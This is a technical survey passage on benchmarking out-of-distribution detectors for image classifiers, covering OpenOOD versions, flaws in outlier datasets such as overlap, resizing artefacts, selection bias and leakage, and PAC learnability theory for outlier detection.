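When a group has only two sets, one very high result can decide the ranking. In the comparison by Denipitiyage and colleagues, OE has the best near-OOD average on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, about seven points above the next-best detector. That average combines 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet with 76.7% on CIFAR-10, where plain MSP gets 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's lead to its training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet but share no classes with it. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well OE detects near outliers in general.

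### The same detectors with new outliers

The change from version 1 to version 1.5 is a rough natural experiment. Both versions draw their near outliers for CIFAR from the same two collections, but version 1.5 replaces all the near-outlier sets for ImageNet. The table compares the near-OOD AUROC of KNN and MSP on the same network architecture in both versions.

| Known dataset | Near sets | KNN, version 1 | KNN, version 1.5 | MSP, version 1 | MSP, version 1.5 |
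|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same collections | 90.5% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | same collections | 79.9% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet | replaced | 80.8% | 71.1% | 69.3% | 76.0% |

Neither KNN's score nor MSP's changed by much more than a point on CIFAR, but on ImageNet KNN went from 11.5 points ahead of MSP to 4.9 points behind. Changes in the code could have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues also fixed bugs, and the basic Mahalanobis detector rose from 66.5% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10's near group even though the outliers there hardly changed. But KNN and MSP were stable on CIFAR, so the new outliers are the most plausible explanation for their reversal on ImageNet.

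Two changes in particular would have helped MSP. The first was dropping ImageNet-O, which version 1 had included. Zhang and colleagues left it out because they regard it as biased, since its images were selected specifically to defeat MSP on a ResNet-50 network, the combination Yang and colleagues tested. The second change was moving iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. In the ImageNet-200 results, KNN does better than MSP on both of these sets and worse on SSB-hard and NINCO, so the new grouping replaced near sets that favoured KNN with two that favour MSP.

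### The case for a fixed suite

Despite these swings, a fixed suite is better than the earlier practice of letting researchers choose their own test sets. They could leave out the sets on which their method failed, and several also tuned their detectors on the test outliers. With a fixed suite, a researcher whose new detector misses scene outliers can't leave out Places365 unnoticed. The choice of sets may still favour some methods, but researchers proposing a new method don't control it, and critics can examine it.

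OpenOOD publishes the score for each outlier set, so a reader can remove MNIST from the average or double the weight of Places365 without running a network. This makes up for much of the average's arbitrariness. Version 1.5's results are also considerably more trustworthy than version 1's because it uses separate training outliers and repeated runs.

Detectors tested on the same outliers can still differ in other ways, such as how long their networks were trained. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 passes through the data. Their figures for the older methods match those of Zhang and colleagues, whose standard networks had 100 passes. Some of the new detector's advantage might therefore come from longer training.

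### Outliers graded by difficulty

An evaluator can sort outliers into many levels of difficulty instead of sorting whole datasets into near and far. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed a benchmark that does this in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues describe and criticise it. The benchmark starts with a trained ImageNet classifier and one detector, and uses images from ImageNet-21K as outliers. The evaluator groups the outliers by difficulty, as measured by the detector's own scores, then computes AUROC for each group and plots it against difficulty.

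The six CIFAR-100 outlier sets can give a small example of what such a curve adds. The sets are ordered separately for each detector, from hardest to easiest.

| Level | MSP | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | MNIST, 76.1% | Places365, 42.3% |
| 2 | Textures, 77.3% | CIFAR-10, 43.9% |
| 3 | SVHN, 78.4% | Tiny ImageNet, 48.8% |
| 4 | CIFAR-10, 78.5% | SVHN, 53.8% |
| 5 | Places365, 79.2% | Textures, 69.8% |
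| Easiest | Tiny ImageNet, 82.1% | MNIST, 98.2% |

MSP's results lie within six points of each other, while MDSEns's range from worse than chance to almost perfect. A single average doesn't show this difference, which matters to an operator who can't predict which outliers will turn up.

The table also illustrates the main objection that Zhang and colleagues raise. Each level contains different images for different detectors, so detectors compared at the same level aren't tested on the same outliers. MNIST, for example, is the hardest set for MSP and the easiest for MDSEns. They also object to the amount of computation, since the evaluator has to score nearly all of ImageNet-21K again for every combination of classifier and detector.

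The first objection is decisive for a leaderboard, where everyone needs the same test. It matters less to someone who has already chosen a system and wants to know how badly it can fail, because they need the outliers that are hardest for that system. A compromise would be to grade the outliers once, by a rule that doesn't involve any of the competing detectors, such as how closely people think each image resembles a known class.

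### Other kinds of outlier test

OpenOOD's first version also had benchmarks from two neighbouring fields. Four came from open-set recognition, and each splits a single dataset by class, such as six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four. The protocol averages the results over five different splits, so they depend less on which classes serve as outliers. Yang and colleagues found that methods that did well on these splits usually did well on the near groups too. Zhang and colleagues left the splits out of version 1.5 because a network trained on six classes does not represent a realistic classifier well.

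The ninth benchmark, MVTec-AD, came from industrial inspection. The detector is trained only on images of flawless products of one type and must then find defects such as scratches. Yang and colleagues also tried some inspection methods on the ordinary outlier sets, ignoring the class labels. One of them, DRÆM, compares an image with a reconstruction of it. On CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4% on version 1's far group, while the best of the 13 post-hoc detectors from out-of-distribution and open-set research scored 82.4%. On the near group, it scored only 72.7%, against 81.0% for the best of the 13. A method can therefore do well on far outliers without any information about the classes, presumably because the images look so different.

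Benchmark suites can even differ on whether an image is an outlier. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test counts the cartoons and sketches in ImageNet-R as known inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the `pytorch-ood` library's evaluation favours detectors that reject such images. Flagging a cartoon of a dog as an outlier therefore raises a detector's score in `pytorch-ood` but lowers it in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test.

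## Overlap, artefacts and leakage in outlier datasets

Benchmark designers can reasonably disagree about whether a cartoon of a dog is an outlier, but many outlier sets also contain plain errors. Some of the "outliers" show known classes, some carry traces of resizing software, and some belong to a class the classifier was trained on. These faults don't all shift scores in the same direction, so an evaluator can't correct for them with a single adjustment. The easiest way to check for them is to look at the images.

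### Known objects among the outliers

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected twelve outlier sets used with ImageNet. The share of images showing an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes ranged from 2.5% to 59.5%. Sometimes a whole outlier category falls within a known class. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the example of "hayfield", which overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the category is new but the picture contains a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

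A good detector accepts these images, and the test counts each acceptance as a miss. Suppose they make up a share $c$ of the outlier set and score just like other known images. For a detector whose AUROC on the real outliers is $A$ and whose miss rate at 5% false alarms is $m$,

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{measured miss rate} = (1-c)\,m + 0.95\,c$$

Even a perfect detector then looks flawed.

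| Share of known objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | Its miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |
| 20.2% (ImageNet-O) | 0.90 | 19% |
| 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong network. The best detector missed 18.0% of ImageNet-O, slightly less than the table gives for a perfect detector. It presumably rejected some of the images with known objects, perhaps because the object was small or half hidden.

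Overlap can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a fifth of an outlier set shows known objects. Detector E misses 10% of the real outliers and accepts 95% of the known objects, so its measured miss rate is 27%. Detector F misses 15% of the real outliers but accepts only 60% of the known objects, so its measured miss rate is 24%. F scores better because it rejects more of the known objects, which it should accept. Bitterwolf and colleagues object to overlap because it penalises stronger models.

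Their hand-checked replacement, NINCO, has 64 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also pooled the clean images from eleven older sets. On EVA02-L, the best detector missed 12.2% of the pool, while the lowest miss rates on the eleven full sets average about 23%. The comparison is rough because the pool mixes the sets in different proportions, but it suggests that overlap accounts for much of the apparent error.

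To check a new outlier set, a team can inspect a random sample. If 300 random images contain no known object, the share of images with known objects in the full set is very probably below 1%. Inspecting only the images that the detector missed introduces a new bias, because the team would remove the known objects that its detector accepted and keep those that it rejected, which would still count as correct detections.

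### What a similarity search can find

Software can search a whole collection for overlap. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) did this as a side check in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, an audit of detectors on seventeen datasets. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how closely each image resembled its nearest neighbour among 25,000 ImageNet validation images. The other 25,000 served as known inputs. The outliers were 5,000 images from each of four usual sources: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

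Places and ImageNet's validation set share one confirmed duplicate, a photograph filed under "igloo" in Places. The two files differ only in encoding. At the similarity threshold that 95% of known images pass, between 93.7% and 99.3% of outliers also pass, depending on their source.

This result means that similarity to the nearest ImageNet image can't separate the two groups at this threshold, since random scores would also let 95% of outliers through. It doesn't mean that almost all the outliers are contaminated, and De la Jara and colleagues say that the probe doesn't estimate contamination. In the same study, two detectors that compare CLIP's embedding of the image with its embeddings of class names, MCM and NegLabel, missed only 42.7% and 26.0% of outliers from these four sources.

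A similarity search is still a good way to find candidates for inspection. The team sorts the pairs by similarity, and a person inspects the closest few hundred. One duplicate in a set of 10,000 images changes the miss rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but dozens would suggest that the two collections share a source. For the vehicle system, duplicates would most likely come from video. If snowplough frames and bus frames come from the same recording, the same parked van may appear in both sets.

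### Overlap in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class, and an outlier detector then scores every box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard benchmark for this task. In the benchmark, object detectors learn the classes of either Pascal-VOC, a collection with 20 categories, or BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. The outlier images come from COCO and Open Images. Every box drawn on them counts as a mistake that the outlier detector should flag, on the assumption that none of these images shows a class the object detector has learned.

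Outlier images can contain objects from the known classes. Montoya and colleagues found people, some of them unlabelled, and dining tables, a Pascal-VOC class, in images where only the cutlery, glasses and food were labelled. These images lower an outlier detector's score when it accepts a correct box around a person. To clean the sets, they first removed images whose labels matched a known class, then checked the rest by eye. Comparing labels alone would have missed the unlabelled objects.

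The benchmark also makes systems look better than they are, because it scores only the boxes a model draws and so drops any image in which the model finds nothing. With Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, trained on BDD100k, this happened to 59% of the Open Images outliers and 45% of the COCO outliers. If a vehicle system draws no box around a snowplough, it has missed the snowplough, but its AUROC stays the same. The remedy is to count how many of the labelled unknown objects the system finds, ignores or mistakes for a known class.

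### Artefacts from resizing and cropping

An outlier set with no known objects can still be a bad test, because its images may differ from the known ones in some trivial way. CIFAR images are 32 pixels square, so Liang and colleagues made outliers of the same size by shrinking or cropping larger pictures from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Many later papers reused these files.

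*CSI* (2020) reports that the shrunken images contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation, and tests how much this gives away. The test uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

and takes as the outlier score how far this total lies from the average for the training images. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset.

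| Outliers | AUROC of the pixel score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunk in the usual files | 95.7% |
| LSUN, resized correctly | 44.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, shrunk in the usual files | 90.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, resized correctly | 52.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

ODIN, a tuned detector running on a full Wide ResNet classifier, had an AUROC of 92.1% on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, only slightly better than a sum over pixels. ODIN may have been responding to the pictures' content, but that can't be determined from a test on those files.

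The result for house numbers is harder to judge. *CSI* reports no resizing fault in that dataset, whose images may just have larger plain areas than CIFAR photographs. If real outliers differ from known inputs in the same way, it is valid for a detector to use the difference. An artefact is misleading because it comes from how the test files were made and will be absent when the detector is in use.

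*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) isolates the effect of resizing software by shrinking the same LSUN photographs with several interpolation methods. Detection results varied widely between the resized versions for all the detectors and metrics compared.

Cropping caused a different problem. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), the cropped files have a black frame two pixels wide. The paper reports these AUROCs for a DenseNet with cropped LSUN images as outliers, with and without the frame.

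| Detector | CIFAR-10, framed | CIFAR-10, corrected | CIFAR-100, framed | CIFAR-100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.6% | 93.7% | 82.9% | 78.5% |
| ODIN | 97.8% | 94.6% | 92.6% | 84.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 83.6% | 66.5% | 63.9% |

The frame inflates ODIN's results most, by nearly eight points on CIFAR-100. MSP has no settings to tune, so its gain comes from the frame alone. The Mahalanobis detector's fall on CIFAR-10 comes indirectly, through tuning. The experiment tuned each detector on one outlier set at a time and tested it on the others, so framed images in the tuning set can distort results on sets without faults. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on SVHN fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when the framed files replaced the corrected ones, although the SVHN images were the same.

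The pixel score is a good routine check. If it separates a team's outliers from its known images, the team should find out why before crediting the detector. A second check is to process known images the same way as the outliers. For example, the snowplough images might come from another infrared camera and have had their contrast rescaled. If known images of buses also get high scores after the same rescaling, the detector is reacting to the contrast.

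### Outliers chosen to fool one network

ImageNet-O has the opposite bias for some detectors. According to *RobustART* (2021), the dataset's creators took images from the larger ImageNet collection, removed those in the 1,000 standard classes, and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence. MSP on a ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do badly.

Suppose MSP and another detector each miss 30% of 10,000 candidate images, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 3,000 images that MSP missed, MSP's miss rate on the new set is 100% and the other detector's is still 30%, although the two did equally well on the original candidates. In practice, detectors tend to miss the same images, so the other detector's miss rate would also rise, but by less.

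ImageNet-O is much less unusual for other networks. With the best detector for each set, EVA02-L missed 18.0% of ImageNet-O, 21.2% of Textures and 33.1% of SSB-hard. The images in these sets were not selected against EVA02-L.

Selecting confident predictions probably also helps explain why a fifth of ImageNet-O's images show known objects, since a network is more likely to be confident when a known object is present. If 2% of the candidate images contain a known object, and the filter keeps 80% of those but only 10% of the real outliers, 14% of the selected images will contain known objects. Hard outliers collected this way therefore need more careful inspection than a random sample. It also helps to select them with a network and detector that are not in the comparison.

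### A trained class in the outlier set

An AUROC far below chance is a warning that something is wrong with the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector that switches off parts of a network at random and measures how the output changes. The detector got an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents with memos as the outliers. The split was faulty because the network had trained on memos, and memos were also in the data that defined "normal" for the detector. The detector therefore correctly rated memos as more familiar than the known documents in the test.

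Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs.

| Method | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier shown the outlier labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row is a classifier trained on labelled outliers, so it isn't a detector. Its result shows that the information needed to pick out memos was present. Balachandran uses this contrast to test for leaks, suspecting one when such a classifier is almost perfect but the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65. On 52 constructed cases using CIFAR images, the test caught 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. The cases were not independent, and the 0.65 limit came from a single real leak.

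The test flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of known and outlier sets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair, not to a leak, so the study gives no sign of leaks in standard benchmarks. A leak is more likely in a team's own split, for example if the vehicle team names tractors as outliers but forgets to delete them from the training folder. Comparing the class names and file names in the two folders will usually show whether there is a leak, without any statistics.

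### Learning to recognise a dataset

Researchers normally check detectors that learn from outliers by fitting them on part of an outlier set and testing them on the rest. This shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that particular dataset. To measure this effect, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted each detector in two ways, once on half of the outlier set that supplied the test images and once on halves of all the other sets. They kept the known images and the test images the same.

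The table gives average AUROCs for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The detector in the top row does not learn from outliers. It compares an image's distance from the nearest class average with the variance of its distances from all the class averages.

| Fitted to outliers | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
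| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the most flexible of these detectors scores 14 points higher than the unfitted one on outliers from a familiar source, but 6 points lower on outliers from new sources. Ordinary overfitting isn't the main cause of this difference, because when Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights with larger and larger networks, up to about 540,000 parameters, the AUROC on new sources fell by only 0.3 points.

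It matters more whether the detector's input shows which class an image resembles. Suppose the vehicle team fits a detector on images of cattle. If the detector receives the distance to each named class, it can learn that cattle lie fairly close to excavators and far from buses. That rule works on other images of cattle but not on snowploughs. If the detector receives the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, it can't learn this rule. Lee and Kang tried both versions, and the sorted one lost less performance on new sources for every network.

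Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation outliers did not inflate the results, which supports the usual way of tuning detectors such as ReAct. RankOOD's results deserve more suspicion because it fits up to 20 weights. A team that fits more than one constant should leave out each outlier source in turn. Using more sources also helps, since the inflation shrank as Lee and Kang added them and was still shrinking when they ran out.

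### Outliers seen in pretraining

Many networks are pretrained on a large general dataset before they learn their final classes. Krumpl and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD, a set of about 31,800 outliers, comes from ImageNet-21K, which is often used for pretraining. A network may therefore have already learned to recognise the outlier classes, which would make them easier to detect. The same concern applies to SSB-hard.

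Krumpl and colleagues claim that this inflation occurs but do not measure it. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the overlap between NINCO and ImageNet-21K pretraining affected their results and found no substantial difference. This is mildly reassuring for NINCO, but it is little evidence about networks trained on billions of web images, because nobody can list the classes they have seen.

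Whether this exposure is a fault also depends on the use. If the vehicle classifier starts from a network that has seen snowploughs, it will have the same advantage on the road, so a test with snowploughs is fair. The result will be too optimistic only for objects missing from the pretraining data. A team can look for this by dividing its outliers into classes that the pretraining labels include and classes that they don't. One group may just be harder, so a gap in detection performance between them isn't enough evidence. The gap should also be larger for the pretrained network than for one trained from scratch.

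Collecting new images avoids the problem more directly. Krumpl and colleagues photographed over three million small objects, such as grains and nuts, in an industrial sorting machine. They ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. This also leaves little chance of overlap or resizing artefacts, but it works only for objects a team can buy in bulk.

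### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the hardest leftovers

Rozumnyi and colleagues found outliers in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They judged that 962 images did show a known class and set aside 980 as ambiguous. The remaining 655, from 522 classes, became the Fi-ImageNet-1k dataset. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

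Every tested combination of network and detector missed at least 51% of these images at a 5% false alarm rate. For eight networks trained on ImageNet's classes, the lowest miss rate with any of 21 detectors was 64.4%. These rates are unusually high compared with EVA02-L's best results on several other sets.

| Outlier set | Lowest miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
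| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The small size of the set doesn't explain the gap, because the margin of error with 655 images is under four points. IN1k-OOD is slightly harder by AUROC, though, so Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set only at the strict threshold.

The result of about 51% came from SigLIP2, a network that compares images with text. It received the 1,000 known class names, along with thousands of names that a language model had suggested for things similar to each class. When the correct names of the 522 outlier classes replaced these suggestions, its miss rate fell to 6.0%. The network can evidently distinguish a barb from a ray, but it needs barbs to be among the names it receives. This approach might work well for an operator who can list the likely outliers.

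Unlike the other sets, Fi-ImageNet-1k has outliers that went through the same collection process as the known images, so a detector can't separate them by resizing traces or picture style. This advantage may explain some of the difference from NINCO, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The set probably has a weakness too. If ImageNet's training images contain the same kind of labelling error, the networks were trained to classify some barbs as electric rays, and accepting a barb is partly a small version of the trained-class leak. Rozumnyi and colleagues plan to release the images when a venue accepts the paper, so outside checks of the labels will have to wait.

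The images are also a very selective sample. ImageNet's human labellers once mistook each of them for a known class, and more than half are close relatives of that class. Inputs to a working system are seldom selected this way. A road camera records cows and fallen branches as well as snowploughs that look like lorries. With EVA02-L, the Mahalanobis-type detector missed 65% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k and 17% of those in NINCO. If the vehicle system missed lookalikes and other outliers at these respective rates, its overall miss rate would be about 22% if lookalikes were 10% of the outliers and about 46% if they were 60%.

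The hard outliers left in a test set therefore represent those a detector meets in use only if an earlier step has already removed the easy ones from its inputs. This happens in a parts catalogue where staff have sorted every photograph by hand, because any outlier left in a category has already fooled a person. For the road camera, Fi-ImageNet-1k is better evidence of how badly a detector can do on lookalikes than of how often it will fail.

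## What can be learned without seeing the outliers

Even a carefully checked outlier set covers only some of the objects that might pass the camera. Developers also build most detectors from known inputs alone, which can work only if those inputs contain some clue about where outliers will fall. An example with a very simple sensor shows that they may contain none.

Suppose an infrared camera's resolution is so low that every vehicle appears as one of two shapes, long ($a$) or short ($b$). Half of the known vehicles appear as $a$ and half as $b$. On one road the outliers are all snowploughs, which appear as $a$. On another they are all quad bikes, which appear as $b$. A detector can score $a$ above $b$, score $b$ above $a$, or give both the same score. The table gives the AUROC for each choice.

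| Detector | Snowploughs only | Quad bikes only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ scores higher | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $b$ scores higher | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| both score the same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If $a$ scores higher, a snowplough ties with half of the known vehicles and scores above the other half, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A quad bike ties with half and scores below the other half, which gives an AUROC of 0.25. The known vehicles are the same on both roads, so no number of training images will help a developer choose between the two rankings.

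### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of this problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when an algorithm can get close to the best possible result from a finite sample.

In their framework, a domain is a distribution of known inputs mixed with a distribution of outliers. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled known inputs and no outliers. It must return a function from a fixed collection, such as all the functions that a particular network can compute. For a given set of domains, detection is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

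$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\sup_r \text{AUROC}(r) - \text{AUROC}(A(S))\big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the set. Here $S$ is the training sample, $r$ is any ranking in the collection, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm's expected shortfall from the best available ranking must vanish, at a rate that holds for all the domains at once.

The definition of learnability under risk has the same form:

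$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S)) - \inf_h R(h)\big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

The risk $R(h)$ is the average loss of a rule $h$ that labels every input as either a known class or "outlier". Unlike AUROC, it depends on a threshold and on the base rate.

Both definitions compare the algorithm with the best function in the collection, which may itself perform poorly. If the outliers had the same distribution as the known inputs, every algorithm would rank them as well as the best function does, so detection would count as learnable even though it would be useless.

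The coarse camera fails the AUROC definition if the set of domains includes both roads. An algorithm that sees only known vehicles behaves the same way on each road, and AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. An algorithm that came close to the best ranking on both roads would therefore come close to the average of the two best values on any mixture. This leads to what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. For two outlier distributions $O$ and $O'$ that can accompany the same known inputs, and any weight $\alpha$, learnability requires

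$$\alpha \sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; O) + (1-\alpha) \sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; O') = \sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; \alpha O + (1-\alpha) O')$$

For equal numbers of snowploughs and quad bikes, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.5.

The linear condition under risk concerns the base rate $\pi$. With $R_{\text{in}}$ as the average loss on known inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ as the average loss on outliers, it is

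$$\inf_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

A single rule must do as well as any other on known inputs and as well as any other on outliers. With the coarse camera, the road with only snowploughs already violates this condition. Suppose each error has a loss of 1 and we ignore the classes of the known vehicles. Accepting everything gives zero loss on known vehicles and rejecting everything gives zero loss on snowploughs, so the right side is zero. But any rule has to treat all inputs at $a$ alike. Accepting them gives an expected loss of $\pi$ and rejecting them gives $(1-\pi)/2$, so accepting is better when outliers make up less than a third of the traffic and rejecting is better when they make up more. Training images of known vehicles don't show whether the share of outliers is above or below a third.

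### When known inputs and outliers overlap

An algorithm can learn ordinary classification for all distributions at once if the collection of functions is simple enough. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible for outlier detection when the domains include every combination of known inputs and outliers. Detection is then not learnable under AUROC if two rankings in the collection put some pair of inputs in opposite orders, or under risk if the collection has more than one way of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected. Any collection rich enough to be useful meets these conditions.

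Overlap is the main obstacle in these proofs, as it is for the coarse camera, which can produce the same input for a known vehicle and an outlier. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible.

The formal definition of an outlier distribution that Zhang and colleagues give in OpenOOD allows this kind of overlap. It requires that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region in the joint space of inputs and labels contains more than $\delta$ of the outliers' probability and essentially none of the known distribution's. For example, a picture of a car is out-of-distribution for a dataset of animals because the dataset never pairs such a picture with the label "car". By the same reasoning, snowploughs at $a$ are out-of-distribution because no known vehicle at $a$ has the label "snowplough". But a detector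 receives only the input, so it can't tell them from known vehicles at $a$.

The definition also seems to cover inputs that a detector should accept under OpenOOD's rules. A training set of only photographs contains no cartoon of a dog labeled "dog", yet cartoons of known classes count as known in the full-spectrum test.

Zhang and colleagues then define the aim of detection as minimising the "open space risk", which in the terms used here is

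$$\frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{miss rate} + \text{share of known inputs accepted}}$$

A detector that accepts 1% of known inputs and no outliers has an open space risk of zero. One that accepts 95% of known inputs and 1% of outliers has a risk of about 1%, so it counts as worse, although almost any operator would prefer it. The formula does not directly penalize false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers more often use metrics such as AUROC.

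### Why separating the distributions is not enough

Even when no input can be both known and an outlier, the collection of functions may be too simple to separate the two. For example, suppose a detector measures one temperature and accepts only values within a single interval. Known vehicles have temperatures of 1 or 3, equally often, and outliers have a temperature of 2. The interval from 1 to 3 accepts every known vehicle, and a short interval around 1 rejects every outlier, but no interval does both. The best choice again depends on the base rate.

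Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result using the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For single intervals it is 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three points and rejects the middle one. Detection under risk is not learnable for all non-overlapping distributions if

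- the VC dimension is finite,
- every input is rejected by at least one function in the collection, and
- there is no limit on how many inputs a function can accept.

To see roughly why, take a large finite set of inputs that one of the functions accepts in full. Because the VC dimension is finite, the set has a part that none of the functions separates exactly from the rest. Suppose the known inputs are spread over that part and the outliers all sit at a single point elsewhere in the set. That point can't be identified from the training data, so a safe detector would have to accept the whole part and reject everything else in the set, which none of the functions does.

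In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem applies to them when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The corresponding theorem for AUROC applies even to some finite input spaces. It assumes that any input can receive the highest outlier score. If the collection's pairwise comparisons have a VC dimension of $d$, learning fails once there are at least $(28d + 14)\log(14d + 7)$ possible inputs, which is about 1,470 for $d = 10$.

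### Finite inputs and compatible outliers

When there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a large enough collection, a simple detector works. It accepts the inputs that appear in the training data and rejects everything else. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarms decline as training examples are added. With $k$ possible inputs and $n$ training examples, the expected false-alarm rate is at most $k/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 examples, that bound is 3.7%.

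Fang and colleagues show that when there is one known class, learning under risk in this setting requires a collection that contains almost every possible accept-or-reject rule. Learning under AUROC requires a collection that contains a perfect ranking for each domain. They also show that for fully connected networks, including those whose output feeds into MSP, ODIN's temperature-scaled softmax or the energy score, some architecture makes non-overlapping detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Larger versions of that architecture work too.

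They describe this as theoretical support for those three detectors, but the support is weak. The number of possible digital images is always finite, but even an 8 × 8 image with 256 grey levels has about $10^{154}$ possible values. A detector that accepted only images on a list would reject nearly every new picture of a bus. The theorem also guarantees only that some learning algorithm exists, which may not be the usual one of training a classifier and then computing MSP.

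Fang and colleagues call a set of domains compatible if, for each known distribution, a single rule comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss both on the known inputs and on every outlier distribution that may occur with them. If the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible known distributions, detection is learnable under risk if and only if the domains are compatible. With enough training data, the algorithm can identify the known distribution and return a rule chosen in advance for it.

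For the vehicle system, someone might give the algorithm a list that pairs the distribution of summer traffic with combine harvesters as outliers, and the distribution of winter traffic with snowploughs or gritting lorries. If one rule handles winter traffic and both winter outliers, the algorithm only needs the training images to identify the season. All its information about outliers comes from the list.

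Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learned when known inputs and outliers together fill the whole input space, with a combined density that stays between fixed limits. If the two do not overlap, known inputs can't be extremely rare anywhere within their own region, so a large area without training examples must belong to the outliers. This result still requires a collection of rules that has limited complexity and includes a perfect rule for every domain.

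### How a minimum distance helps

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) look for more realistic assumptions that make detection possible. They mostly ignore the class labels and allow the algorithm to return any accept-or-reject rule, so a simple collection of functions is no longer an obstacle. They call detection uniformly learnable if an algorithm can reach the required accuracy on every domain with one sample size fixed in advance, and non-uniformly learnable if the number of samples it needs may depend on the domain.

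The table gives their main results. The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can occur, and a region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

| What the algorithm may assume | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | no | no |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | yes | if known inputs have a bounded range |
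| The supports do not overlap, and the known inputs or the outliers have a smooth density | yes | if known inputs have a bounded range |
| The supports do not overlap, and the known support is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |
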